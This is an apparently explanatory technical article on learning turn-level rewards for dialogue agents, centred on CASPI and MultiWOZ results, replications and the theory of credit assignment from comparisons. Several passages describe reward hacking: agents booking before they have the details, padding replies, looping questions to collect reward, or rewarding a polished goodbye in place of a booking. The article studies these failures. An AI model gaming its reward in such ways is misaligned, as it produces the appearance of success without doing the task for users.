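The booking gets about nine times as much reward as the goodbye. Only the proportions matter, because with the identity link, halving every reward leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged.

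The goodbye gets a little credit, perhaps because the training metric includes BLEU, which rises when the goodbye is worded like the clerk's. The network's output also cannot be exactly zero.

These rewards look sensible, but they are a single example that Ramachandran and colleagues chose and interpreted afterwards. The researchers did not check the rewards against people's judgments of which turns mattered, or against what happens when the agent handles one turn differently.

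### Weighting the clerks' turns

In the last step, the agent learns from the clerks' replies by minimising a weighted loss:

loss = −Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, g) · log π(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is what the clerk did at turn t, g is the user's goal and R is the learned reward. If every weight were 1, this would be ordinary imitation. The learned weights make the agent copy the clerks' bookings more closely than their goodbyes.

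The weights can change the agent's behaviour considerably. Suppose that in some situation 80% of clerks ask for a missing detail and 20% book at once. The loss is lowest when the agent chooses each action in proportion to its frequency times its reward. If asking has a reward of 0.06 and booking has 0.23, then

P(book) = (0.2 × 0.23) / (0.2 × 0.23 + 0.8 × 0.06) = 0.49

The agent would book immediately about half the time, compared with a fifth for the clerks. An agent that fits the data perfectly never takes an action that no clerk took, however high the reward would be.

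Ramachandran and colleagues define the weight as either the turn's own reward, as above, or the return, which adds the rewards of all later turns. Without discounting, the returns would give the four turns of the train booking 40%, 35%, 23% and 2% of the weight, so the question about the day would count most. Feng and colleagues describe CASPI's loss with the turn's own reward and use that version in their system.

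The "safe" in CASPI's name refers to a second loss, which raises the probability of actions with a high expected return but limits the new policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from an estimate of the clerks' policy. The aim is for the new policy to be, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the clerks'. Because the learned reward is used to measure "worse", the guarantee applies to actual dialogue quality only as far as that reward reflects it.

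Ramachandran and colleagues trained the highest-scoring version of CASPI with weighted imitation alone. This version builds on MinTL, a dialogue agent based on the pretrained language model BART. They left out the second loss because it applies to dialogue acts, which MinTL does not produce.

### Results on MultiWOZ

Ramachandran and colleagues tested CASPI on 1,000 conversations that they had kept out of training. Their CASPI figures are medians of five runs.

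| Agent | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 72.79 | 60.45 | 16.93 | 83.55 |
| DAMD with CASPI | 89.1 | 76.1 | 18.08 | 100.68 |
| MinTL | 84.88 | 74.91 | 17.89 | 97.79 |
| MinTL with CASPI, partial credit | 94.59 | 85.59 | 17.96 | 108.05 |
| MinTL with CASPI, all-or-nothing success | 93.79 | 84.88 | 17.47 | 106.81 |
| LAVA | 91.80 | 81.80 | 12.03 | 98.47 |

The learned reward raised MinTL's combined score by 10.26 points. Nearly all of the gain came from inform and success, while BLEU hardly changed. DAMD gained more, and with CASPI it scored higher than the original MinTL despite having no pretrained language model.

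These comparisons favour CASPI because its reward came from the same metrics used to evaluate it, whereas DAMD and MinTL were trained only to imitate the clerks. LAVA is a somewhat fairer comparison because it was trained on the success rate. CASPI scored 3.79 points higher than LAVA on success and 5.93 higher on BLEU, although BLEU was part of CASPI's training metric and not LAVA's.

Ramachandran and colleagues also do not report a simple control with hand-set weights, such as half the usual weight for every goodbye. Some of the gain might come just from training less on pleasantries.

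In an easier version of the task, the agent receives the correct belief state instead of inferring it. DAMD with CASPI had a combined score of 111.15 there, compared with 109.40 for the agent that Wang and colleagues trained with a success reward and a language model. Ramachandran and colleagues write that CASPI needed only 75% of the data to match that agent. Their figures support this for BLEU, but not for success rate (81.4% against 84.7%) or combined score (107.0 against 109.40).

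### Training on less data

Ramachandran and colleagues also trained MinTL with CASPI on small subsets of the data, the smallest with about 420 conversations. The combined scores below are calculated from the inform, success and BLEU figures they report.

| Share of training data | MinTL | With CASPI, partial credit | With CASPI, all-or-nothing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82.2 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
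| 10% | 87.9 | 91.3 | 100.1 |
| 20% | 88.5 | 99.1 | 102.4 |

CASPI helped at every training set size. With all-or-nothing success and 10% of the data, it scored higher overall than the original MinTL trained on all the data, because its inform and success rates were better. Its BLEU was lower, at 14.48 compared with 17.89.

All-or-nothing success did much better than partial credit at 10% and somewhat better at 20%, despite the argument that a sum of turn rewards cannot reproduce it. With the full data, partial credit was ahead by 1.24 points. The partial-credit score also fell when the data doubled from 5% to 10%, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. (The small-data agents used rewards for the text of replies, while the full-data agents used rewards for dialogue acts, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.)

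### A second team's results

Feng and colleagues, some of whom also worked at Salesforce, ran CASPI's published code five times with different random seeds. The mean combined score was 104.78, which is 3.27 points below the published figure.

Feng and colleagues note that the original figure was a median, but this explains little of the gap, since the median of their own five runs was 105.03. Even their best run scored only 105.81. The cause of the remaining difference is unclear. The rerun still puts CASPI 7 points ahead of MinTL, although they took MinTL's score from its original paper instead of rerunning it.

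Their own agents use the RewardNet and RewardMLE objectives, which rank several dialogues at once. The scores in the table are means over five runs, except MinTL's, which is its published score.

| Agent | Combined score |
|---|---|
| MinTL | 97.78 |
| CASPI, rerun | 104.78 |
| RewardNet, three dialogues at a time | 106.27 |
| RewardMLE, five dialogues at a time | 106.40 |
| RewardNet with policy gradient | 106.83 |
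| RewardMLE with policy gradient | 106.54 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the gain over CASPI to comparing more dialogues at once. But they also replaced CASPI's small reward network with part of a pretrained language model, and their reward function scores the text of each reply, whereas CASPI's scored dialogue acts. These changes could account for some of the 1.5-point difference between CASPI and RewardNet.

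The last two agents in the table also learn from their own replies. The reward network scores each reply, and training shifts the agent towards higher-scoring ones. Feng and colleagues do this with the *Gumbel-softmax* method, which temporarily replaces a single word choice with a smooth mixture of words. They can then calculate how a small change in the mixture would affect the reward, and the updates are less noisy than those of REINFORCE.

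In a toy problem with 30 options, REINFORCE settled on a poor option while Gumbel-softmax found the best one. But on MultiWOZ, Gumbel-softmax added only 0.56 points to RewardNet's score and 0.14 to RewardMLE's. Weighted imitation alone had already produced most of the improvement over MinTL.

Feng and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of whether learned rewards help. They trained a newer dialogue agent, GALAXY, without the rewards and in two versions with them, using the same five seeds each time. Both versions with rewards include the policy gradient.

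| Seed | GALAXY alone | With RewardNet | With RewardMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 109.47 | 106.18 | 107.19 |
| 333 | 100.07 | 103.95 | 105.07 |
| 555 | 105.36 | 107.14 | 109.17 |
| 777 | 104.96 | 108.30 | 110.31 |
| 999 | 102.44 | 107.29 | 106.90 |
| Mean | 104.46 | 106.57 | 107.73 |

The rewards raised the score for four seeds and lowered it for one. The average gains, 2.11 and 3.27 points, are much smaller than the 10 points first reported for MinTL, perhaps because GALAXY was already a stronger agent. Five runs are also too few to confirm an improvement. A paired t-test on these figures gives p-values of about 0.2 for RewardNet and 0.08 for RewardMLE.

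GALAXY's own scores vary by more than 9 points across seeds. Reporting only the best run could therefore show a bigger improvement than either reward produced on average.

### Comparing scores between papers

Research teams have also prepared the MultiWOZ data and calculated its metrics in different ways. Nekvinda and Dušek identified these inconsistencies in 2021 and released standard evaluation scripts. *BORT* (2022), which introduces a dialogue agent of that name, lists several systems' scores under these scripts, and some are much lower than in earlier comparisons.

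| System | Combined score in earlier comparisons | With the standard scripts |
|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 83.55, or 88.30 with extra training data | 69.2 |
| SOLOIST | 95.74 | 91.0 |
| UBAR | 98.56 | 94.5 |

No fixed correction converts the old scores into the new ones. DAMD lost at least 14 points, mostly on inform and success, while SOLOIST lost about 5, mostly on BLEU. The scripts may not explain the whole difference, since the trained models may also have differed. UBAR's original paper reports another score, 105.25, on MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version of the data.

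*BORT* does not include CASPI in its comparison, so it is uncertain how much of CASPI's lead over systems whose scores came from other papers would remain under the standard scripts. The comparison between CASPI and the agents of Feng and colleagues is more reliable because Feng and colleagues ran both themselves and based their code on CASPI's. On MultiWOZ 2.1, CASPI again scored lowest of the three, with 105.40, compared with 106.62 for RewardNet and 107.11 for RewardMLE, both with policy gradient.

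*Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) reports that the MultiWOZ website had adopted the standard scripts by 2022. These scripts still compute inform, success, BLEU and the combined score from replies to recorded users. Some researchers now also let the agent talk to a simulated user, who can react to what the agent says. These conversations have no recorded clerk's replies for comparison, so researchers can calculate only inform and success, using a different script, and lose BLEU, the only one of these measures based on wording.

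### Human ratings

Human ratings are a more independent test of CASPI than the automatic metrics, because CASPI learned from those metrics. Ramachandran and colleagues picked 100 turns at random from the test conversations. They showed 10 people the dialogue up to each turn, then replies from several agents, without naming the agents. The raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and fluency.

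MinTL with CASPI received the highest average score for appropriateness. On fluency, it scored about the same as the original MinTL and SimpleTOD, another agent built on a pretrained language model. Ramachandran and colleagues present the ratings in charts and do not report whether the differences were statistically significant.

The trial therefore suggests that CASPI achieved its higher automatic scores without making replies less sensible. But the raters saw only single replies, so they could not judge whether a whole conversation would have got the user a train ticket.

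Feng and colleagues ran a similar trial with 50 turns and 10 raters. Their agent scored higher than CASPI and GPT-Critic on both appropriateness and fluency, consistent with its higher combined score.

CASPI did less well in a smaller trial by Ramachandran and colleagues, who trained it on 5% of the data and compared it with DAMD trained on all of it. CASPI scored much higher on inform and success, but human raters found its replies less appropriate, so the automatic metrics did not measure something that mattered to people.

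The researchers then added human comparisons to the reward:

1. They trained two CASPI agents on 5% of the data, with different random seeds.
2. Both agents wrote replies for 40 training dialogues, and a person compared each pair of results.
3. The researchers fitted a new reward to a random mixture of these human comparisons and comparisons from the metric.
4. They trained a fresh agent on the same 5% of the data with the new reward.

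Three people rated the agents on 24 test dialogues. The new agent scored higher than the earlier CASPI agent on appropriateness and fluency, and its appropriateness score was similar to that of the fully trained DAMD.

This is encouraging, because 40 comparisons take little effort to collect and they added information to the reward that the metric lacked. But the trial was so small that its result could reflect the taste of a few people or the luck of a single training run. Ramachandran and colleagues do not report repeating it with other seeds, or running a control that ranked the same 40 pairs by the metric instead of by human judgment.

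### Early bookings and padded replies

Ramachandran and colleagues describe two bad habits that CASPI agents sometimes developed, especially when they had little training data. "Greedy" agents booked too early. In one example, the agent books a user's taxi before finding out the destination or departure time. "Cautious" agents wrote long replies containing more information than the user wanted, which lowered the risk of missing a requested detail.

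Both habits can score well because of gaps in the metric. The success rate depends on whether the requested details appear, so extra details don't lower it, though they may lower BLEU. Agents on MultiWOZ also write placeholders, such as a marker for a booking reference number, which another program fills in later. An agent can therefore write the marker without having the information needed to make the booking.

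The weights themselves may encourage early booking. In the example above, the learned rewards raised the share of immediate bookings from 20% to 49%, even though the agent didn't search for loopholes. The reward network takes the belief state as input, so it could learn that booking is worth less when details are missing, but only if early bookings lower the metric.

Agents other than CASPI also book early. In the guest-house conversation that Feng and colleagues print, GPT-Critic confirms a booking for six people without having the day or the length of the stay. At the same point, CASPI asks how many nights the guests will be staying.

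In the 2021 version, Ramachandran and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen metric may pass its biases on to the agent and lead to reward hacking. They suggest that people could judge some or all of the comparisons, but add that this would be expensive and could defeat the purpose of learning from little data.

In the 2022 version, Ramachandran and colleagues call low BLEU a good indicator of reward hacking. It is less reliable for CASPI than for LAVA, because CASPI's training metric includes BLEU. An agent could keep its wording close to the clerks' and still book too early. Low BLEU can also have causes other than reward hacking. With 20% of the data, CASPI's BLEU of 13.65 was not far above LAVA's 12.03, but the original MinTL, which had no reward to exploit, scored only 13.00 with the same data.

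Weighted imitation probably limits how far such gaming can go. LAVA received rewards for its own replies, so training could reinforce any odd reply that raised its success rate. CASPI's weighted imitation applies the learned reward only to replies that human clerks wrote. If the reward network would mistakenly score a nonsensical reply highly, the mistake doesn't affect training unless a clerk wrote that reply. The weights are also never negative, so training moves the agent towards some of the clerks' replies more strongly than others, but never directly away from any of them.

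This protection has a drawback, since an agent that only reweights human behaviour is unlikely to discover a better way of handling a request if no clerk tried it. The policy-gradient agents of Feng and colleagues have more freedom because the reward network also scores the agents' own replies. To keep the agents close to the recorded clerks, Feng and colleagues retain the weighted imitation loss and, in their main experiments, give the policy gradient a coefficient of only 0.1. Raising it to 0.5 increased RewardNet's combined score slightly, to about 107.2. They do not report testing whether the extra freedom led to more reward gaming, and the combined score would not reveal gaming that exploits what the score fails to measure.

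## What comparisons can and cannot say about single steps

In a four-turn dialogue, CASPI gave the booking 52% of the reward and the goodbye 6%. These shares look sensible, but CASPI learned them from comparisons that concerned only each dialogue's total reward. Other ways of dividing the totals might have fitted the comparisons equally well.

### From totals to turns

Suppose the data contain K kinds of turn, such as offering a suitable train or saying goodbye, and a turn of kind k always earns the reward r_k. If n_k(A) is the number of such turns in episode A, then

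R(A) − R(B) = Σ_k [n_k(A) − n_k(B)] · r_k

Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated comparisons of episodes A and B determine the difference between their total rewards. Each pair of episodes therefore gives one linear equation in the K unknown rewards. Comparisons determine every reward only if K of these equations are independent. With fewer, some rewards can change together without affecting any prediction.

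There is still a good reason to expect roughly correct credit, because the effects of the other turns tend to average out over many episodes. A regression separates several causes in the same way, and it relies on three assumptions:

- The turns vary at least partly independently of each other across episodes.
- The outcome is a sum of the turns' separate effects.
- The model's inputs include everything that affects the outcome.

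*The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical study of where to place inspections in a process with many stages, explains why so much depends on the data. The learner observes each step but is not told whether it was correct, so it can test a step only by checking whether outcomes vary with that step.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from the outcomes of whole episodes is statistically no harder than learning from labels on every step, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the episode. The theorem assumes that the data cover the relevant situations and actions. The polynomial factors can also be large in practice. For an episode of T turns, a factor of T² would be 16 for a four-turn booking and 2,500 for a 50-turn task.

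### Turns that always occur together

Suppose the agent books a suitable train whenever it offers one, and never otherwise. Then the offer and the booking enter every total together, and comparisons determine only the sum of their rewards. If that sum is 1, all of these divisions fit equally well:

| Reward for the offer | Reward for the booking | Total for both | Total for the offer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
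| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The differences matter once training produces an agent that offers a train without booking it. With the rewards in the last row, that agent would receive three times as much reward as one that completes the booking.

If both rewards start at zero, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts until each is 0.5. This even split comes from the starting point and is not evidence that the turns matter equally. In a neural network, the split also depends on how the inputs represent each turn.

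CASPI's partly trained models provide some data that separate the two turns, because they make mistakes at different points in a dialogue. Comparing different actions in the same situation is more direct. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that do this for language-model agents by grouping steps with the same context. A step gets no signal if its context occurs only once in the batch, because it has nothing to be compared with, or if every step in its group led to the same return.

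### When success needs two answers

Some tasks violate the assumption that effects add up. When a user asks for a price and a travel time, the dialogue succeeds under MultiWOZ's rule only if the agent gives both. Suppose the agent is equally likely to give both answers, only the price, only the travel time, or neither, and a developer models success as a constant plus a fixed reward for each answer given. The least-squares fit has a constant of −0.25 and a reward of 0.5 per answer.

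| Details the agent gives | Success | Prediction of the additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| Price only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Travel time only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The fitted reward therefore gives 0.5 for delivering only one of the two answers, which the metric counts as a failure. This can change which strategy is best. Suppose the agent can either use an approach that always delivers only the price or try a riskier one that delivers both answers 40% of the time and neither otherwise. The riskier approach has the higher success rate, 40% compared with 0%, but its average fitted reward is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for delivering only the price.

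Fitting comparisons instead of scores does not help. If every pair of different combinations is equally common and equal outcomes count as ties, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives each answer a reward of about 1.29. It predicts that a dialogue with only the price beats one with neither answer 78% of the time, although that pair is labeled a tie.

The least-squares reward for giving the price is 0.5 because the price makes a difference only when the agent also gives the travel time, which it does in half of these dialogues. If the agent gave the travel time in 10% of dialogues, independently of the price, the reward for the price would be 0.1. If it almost always gave the travel time, the reward would be close to 1. Rewards fitted to a weak agent's dialogues can therefore be wrong for the stronger agent they help to train.

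CASPI reduced this problem by giving partial credit for each answered request. Another solution is to let the reward depend on which details the agent has already given. The first answer can then earn 0 and the answer that completes the request 1, which fits the metric exactly. However, a reward of 0.5 for each answer, with a penalty of 0.5 for saying goodbye after only one, fits it exactly too. Richer inputs remove the misfit but allow more ways to divide the same total among the steps.

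### When the inputs leave something out

CASPI's training dialogues came from models at different stages of training, and a model that improves at one thing tends to improve at others. Suppose half the dialogues come from early versions that book the right train 40% of the time and end with a clumsy goodbye, and the other half come from later versions that book it 80% of the time and end with a polished one. Dialogues with polished goodbyes then succeed twice as often, even though the goodbye has no effect on success.

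A reward model that can tell right bookings from wrong ones can still assign reward to the booking. If it cannot, perhaps because the text contains placeholders instead of the train's details, the best remaining clue is how polished the goodbye is. The model then rewards the goodbye, and an agent could collect that reward without booking anything.

### Episodes of different lengths

CASPI's reward network can only give positive rewards, so an extra turn never lowers the total. The rewards for the four-turn booking add up to about 0.44. An agent that did nothing but ask about the travel day eight times would get more, 0.48, if each question earned the same 0.06, though the network might give repeated questions less.

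Weighted imitation protected CASPI's own agent from this, but an agent that learns to maximise the sum of its rewards could exploit it.

Comparing only dialogues of equal length, as CASPI does, cannot determine how much an extra turn is worth, because with the exponential link a constant added to every turn's reward cancels out. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent on a grid that loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. Its best policy is to take the shortest route. If each step earns 1 point instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions make identical predictions for clips of equal length.

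This problem also occurred in experiments. Knox and colleagues found that, with both simulated and human comparisons, the standard formula performed very poorly on grid tasks with a goal unless they corrected for the shift. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by making every episode the same length.

One correction adds zero-reward steps after an episode ends, so that a short run to the goal can be compared with a longer one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding segment pairs that reduce the ambiguity led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every data set tested.

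The identity link is less vulnerable because its predictions depend on the ratio of the totals. If two four-turn episodes have totals of 3 and 1, the better one has a predicted 75% chance of winning. Adding 1 to every turn raises the totals to 7 and 5 and lowers that chance to 58%, so the changed rewards would fit the comparisons less well.

### Reward, value and advantage

Part of the difficulty is that "credit" can refer to several quantities. The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from that point if the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage* measures how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state:

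A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a successful train booking earns a reward of 1 at the end. At the start, the agent has a 50% chance of success. This rises to 60% after it asks for the day, 90% after it offers a suitable train, and 100% after it makes the booking. If the user's replies are predictable, the four turns have these numbers:

| Turn | Agent's action | Reward | Value before the turn | Advantage | Advantage for a perfect agent |
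|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the day | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Offers a suitable train | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | Books it | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | Says goodbye | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The goodbye has the highest reward, while the offer has the highest advantage because this agent often offers the wrong train. The last column shows the *optimal advantage*, which measures each action against a policy that makes no mistakes. Such a policy would succeed from every state in this dialogue, so a correct action doesn't improve the expected outcome and scores zero. A mistake would score below zero.

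A single episode gives a poor estimate of a step's advantage because its outcome also depends on what happens later. *AdaStep* (2026) gives an example from GiGPO, a method that estimates each step's advantage from the returns of sampled episodes. In a task that required cooling, the agent took a cleaning action in four runs. One run succeeded because later actions met the cooling requirement. GiGPO gave the cleaning action an advantage of 4.13 in that run and −0.74 in each of the other three.

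### Potential-based shaping

The reward and advantage columns assign very different credit, yet they fit the same comparisons. The explanation is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give an agent extra guidance. A designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds its change to the reward at each step:

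r′_t = r_t + γ·Φ(s_(t+1)) − Φ(s_t)

With γ = 1, the sum over an episode of T turns is

R′ = R + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + [Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + … + [Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_T)] = R + Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_1)

When the shaping terms are summed over an episode, every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The potential at the end is zero by convention, which leaves only the potential at the start. If two episodes start from states with equal potential, shaping therefore doesn't change the difference between their total rewards.

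Choosing the value function as the potential turns the reward column of the table into the advantage column. The offer's reward of 0 becomes 0 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the goodbye's reward of 1 becomes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Comparisons between bookings with the same starting point therefore cannot favour one column over the other, however many there are.

Ng and colleagues prove that shaping never changes which policies are optimal if the added reward is a change in potential. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, this is the only change with that guarantee when the designer knows nothing more about the environment. Randløv and Alstrøm's extra reward for riding the bicycle toward the goal would have been a change in potential if they had added a matching penalty for riding away from it.

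The ambiguity therefore mostly affects how quickly an agent learns an optimal policy from the rewards, since the advantages provide earlier guidance. It matters much more for weighted imitation, where an agent using the rewards in the table as weights would copy only the goodbye, while the advantages would give the offer 60% of the weight.

The limits of CASPI's network made some of these options harder to learn than others. To reward the goodbye only after successful bookings, the network would need information at that turn about whether the booking had succeeded, but its input includes little of the earlier dialogue. CASPI's rewards may therefore look plausible partly because of the network's limits, and not only because of the comparisons.

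### What unlimited data would determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave ambiguous about the reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Their results assume that the discount factor is known and that the data follow the assumed model exactly. The table lists the results for feedback on episodes and on *fragments*, which are any sequences of consecutive steps.

| Data | What the data leave open |
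|---|---|
| Exact return of every episode | Shaping with zero potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with Bradley–Terry errors | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, without errors | At least the same ambiguities, plus the overall scale of the rewards |
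| Comparisons of fragments, with Bradley–Terry errors | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Most of the ambiguity comes from adding up the rewards rather than from using comparisons, since even knowing the exact return of every episode would hardly reduce it. Comparing fragments removes the ambiguity because a fragment can be a single step, and comparing that step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, reveals its reward.

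A success rate cannot be used to compare parts of an episode, such as the second turn of a dialogue, because it scores only whole episodes. Labels computed from a whole-episode metric therefore always leave the shaping of the reward undetermined. A person, however, can compare short clips, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

An expert's choices do not fully determine the reward either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In their setting, the choices identify the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state.

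### When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

Short clips are informative only if people judge them by the rewards inside the clip, which Knox and colleagues doubt. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has been penalised, so the usual formula favours the first, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

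Knox and colleagues propose that preferences reflect *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

The stars refer to an optimal policy, so regret is the negative sum of the optimal advantages. On the grid where each step has a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it have the same total reward of −2. But the steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4 because the agent must also take two steps back.

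Knox and colleagues paid online workers to compare clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies. The model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do in subjects they know little about.

This question does not arise for labels computed from a metric, because they depend only on the outcome. The two models also agree for whole episodes that start in the same state and have no random events, but they can disagree when there are random events. For example, if a clerk handles a booking perfectly but the last seat has just been taken, the clerk's regret is zero even though the booking fails.

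*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that short clips make it easier to work out which step mattered, but that realistic labels for them should be based on regret. Its simulated comparisons use whole episodes labelled by total reward, even though this makes credit assignment harder.

If people judge by regret and a developer fits the usual sum-of-rewards model, the fitted function estimates the optimal advantage, not the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an agent treats this estimate as a reward. A perfect estimate would do no harm. The best action in every state would score zero and all others would score less, so the agent would maximize its total by taking the best action each time. The optimal advantage is also the original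 reward shaped with V* as the potential. In simulations, agents learned faster from it than from the original reward.

Small errors in the estimates can add up. If asking for the day had an estimated advantage of +0.05 instead of zero, an agent could collect an unlimited total by asking forever. If every loop had a slightly negative total, ending the episode would score higher than continuing, even in a task where the agent should continue.

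Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the sum of the estimates with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. The mistake of maximising the sum was usually harmless in these simulations, but Knox and colleagues warn that it often creates an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

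Mistaking an advantage for a reward can also cause trouble when the environment changes. An advantage includes the consequences of an action in the environment where people judged it. If customers can cancel tickets for free, booking the wrong train is a minor mistake. If the railway then abolishes free cancellation, the advantage learned earlier understates how bad the mistake is. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from data of this kind can be arbitrarily wrong for any action whose consequences differ in the new environment.

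### Whether the credit is causal

Ramachandran and colleagues call their method "pairwise causal reward learning". A causal claim about a turn is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at that point. CASPI learns its rewards from associations between turns and scores in finished dialogues, and these associations may or may not match the turns' causal effects.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and gives conditions for causal claims. It defines the effect of a step as the average difference in outcome between the agent's action and a reference action taken from the same state. Everything after that action must follow the same rules in both cases, including the policy that continues the episode and the test that decides success.

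According to Zhang's first proposition, a developer can measure this effect by restoring the state before the step, running both actions and averaging the differences. In the train booking, the developer would return to the point after the user names the day. If 90% of continuations succeed after a suitable offer and 30% after an unsuitable one, the effect of the suitable offer is 0.6 relative to the unsuitable one. An agent that makes each offer half the time succeeds in 60% of continuations on average, so the effect is 0.3 relative to its usual behaviour, which is the advantage in the earlier table. Both figures are correct because the effect depends on what the action is compared with.

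Restarting the agent in this way also provides useful training rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal reward for single steps when continuations or a verifier are available.

Zhang's second proposition is that the recorded text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine even whether an action helps or harms. In the proof, a hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's action always equals Z, the recorded text before the action is always the same, and every episode succeeds.

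In an example telephone service, Z is 1 if the caller sounds hurried. The clerk hears the caller's tone, but the transcript doesn't record it. The clerk books at once for hurried callers and reads out the options to everyone else. The table shows two possible worlds, with 1 for a call that would succeed and 0 for a call that would fail.

| World | Clerk's action | Unhurried caller | Hurried caller | Average |
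|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Books at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Reads out the options | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Books at once | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Reads out the options | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Booking at once raises the average success rate by 0.5 in World 1 and lowers it by 0.5 in World 2. But the transcripts are the same in both worlds: half the calls contain an immediate booking, half contain a list of options, and all succeed. Every comparison is therefore a tie, which gives no basis for training a reward model to score one action above the other, and more transcripts would not help. If clerks sometimes chose by tossing a coin, some calls would fail, and we could tell from those failures which world is real.

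To draw causal conclusions from records alone, a developer must make two further assumptions. The first is that, in each known situation, the choice of action is unrelated to anything hidden that affects the outcome. The second is that both actions sometimes occur in each of those situations. Zhang examined 42 of the surveyed methods in full and found that 10 explicitly address hidden information. These 42 were not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

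CASPI's training dialogues are less exposed to this problem than the telephone calls are, because partly trained models wrote the replies from text alone and the metric also depended only on text. However, the user's lines were fixed, so even a perfect estimate would measure a reply's effect on a transcript's score rather than on a user.

In a simulated environment, researchers can test directly whether a step was necessary. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes a method that removes one step at a time from a successful episode and replays the remaining actions. In one household task, the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. The visit to the countertop was necessary, because without it the agent could not pick up the knife, clean it or put it down. Four other actions worked when the agent took them but were redundant.

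The replay uses a fixed list of actions, so a step counts as necessary even if a live agent could have managed without it. The effects of single steps also need not add up to the value of the outcome. In the dialogue that needs both a price and a travel time, removing either answer turns a success into a failure, so each answer has an effect of 1, although the success is worth only 1. Zhang's survey covers methods that use the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. This average gives each answer 0.5, which is a reasonable division of the credit but not the effect of removing either answer.

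Restoring a state exactly can be difficult too. Sending the same text to a language model again may not recreate its internal state, and it does not restore a database that the agent has changed. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical runs to measure how much their outcomes vary. If the outcomes of two actions differ by no more than this variation, the difference is not evidence that either action was better.

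## Turn-level rewards for language-model agents

When researchers first trained large language models by reinforcement learning, an episode was usually a single reply, so they did not have to divide credit among turns. The problem of dividing credit returned when they trained these models as agents that search the web, run code or operate software over many turns and get a score only at the end.

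Zhang gives typical episode lengths for several kinds of task. A *token* is a word or a piece of a word.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
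| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Because GRPO does not distinguish between turns, one bad tool call at turn 3 means that dozens of sensible calls after it get the same penalty. One research team found that agents trained this way came to repeat the same safe actions, a pattern it called the "echo trap". Zhang treats this as a result from one study, not a general law.

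In mathematics, a process reward model can help because a checker can often tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A search query is harder to judge before seeing its results. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 explicitly address this difficulty. SWEET-RL and iStar do so by fitting turn rewards to comparisons of whole episodes, as CASPI did, but they build the rewards from a language model's own probabilities.

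### SWEET-RL: a critic with access to the answer

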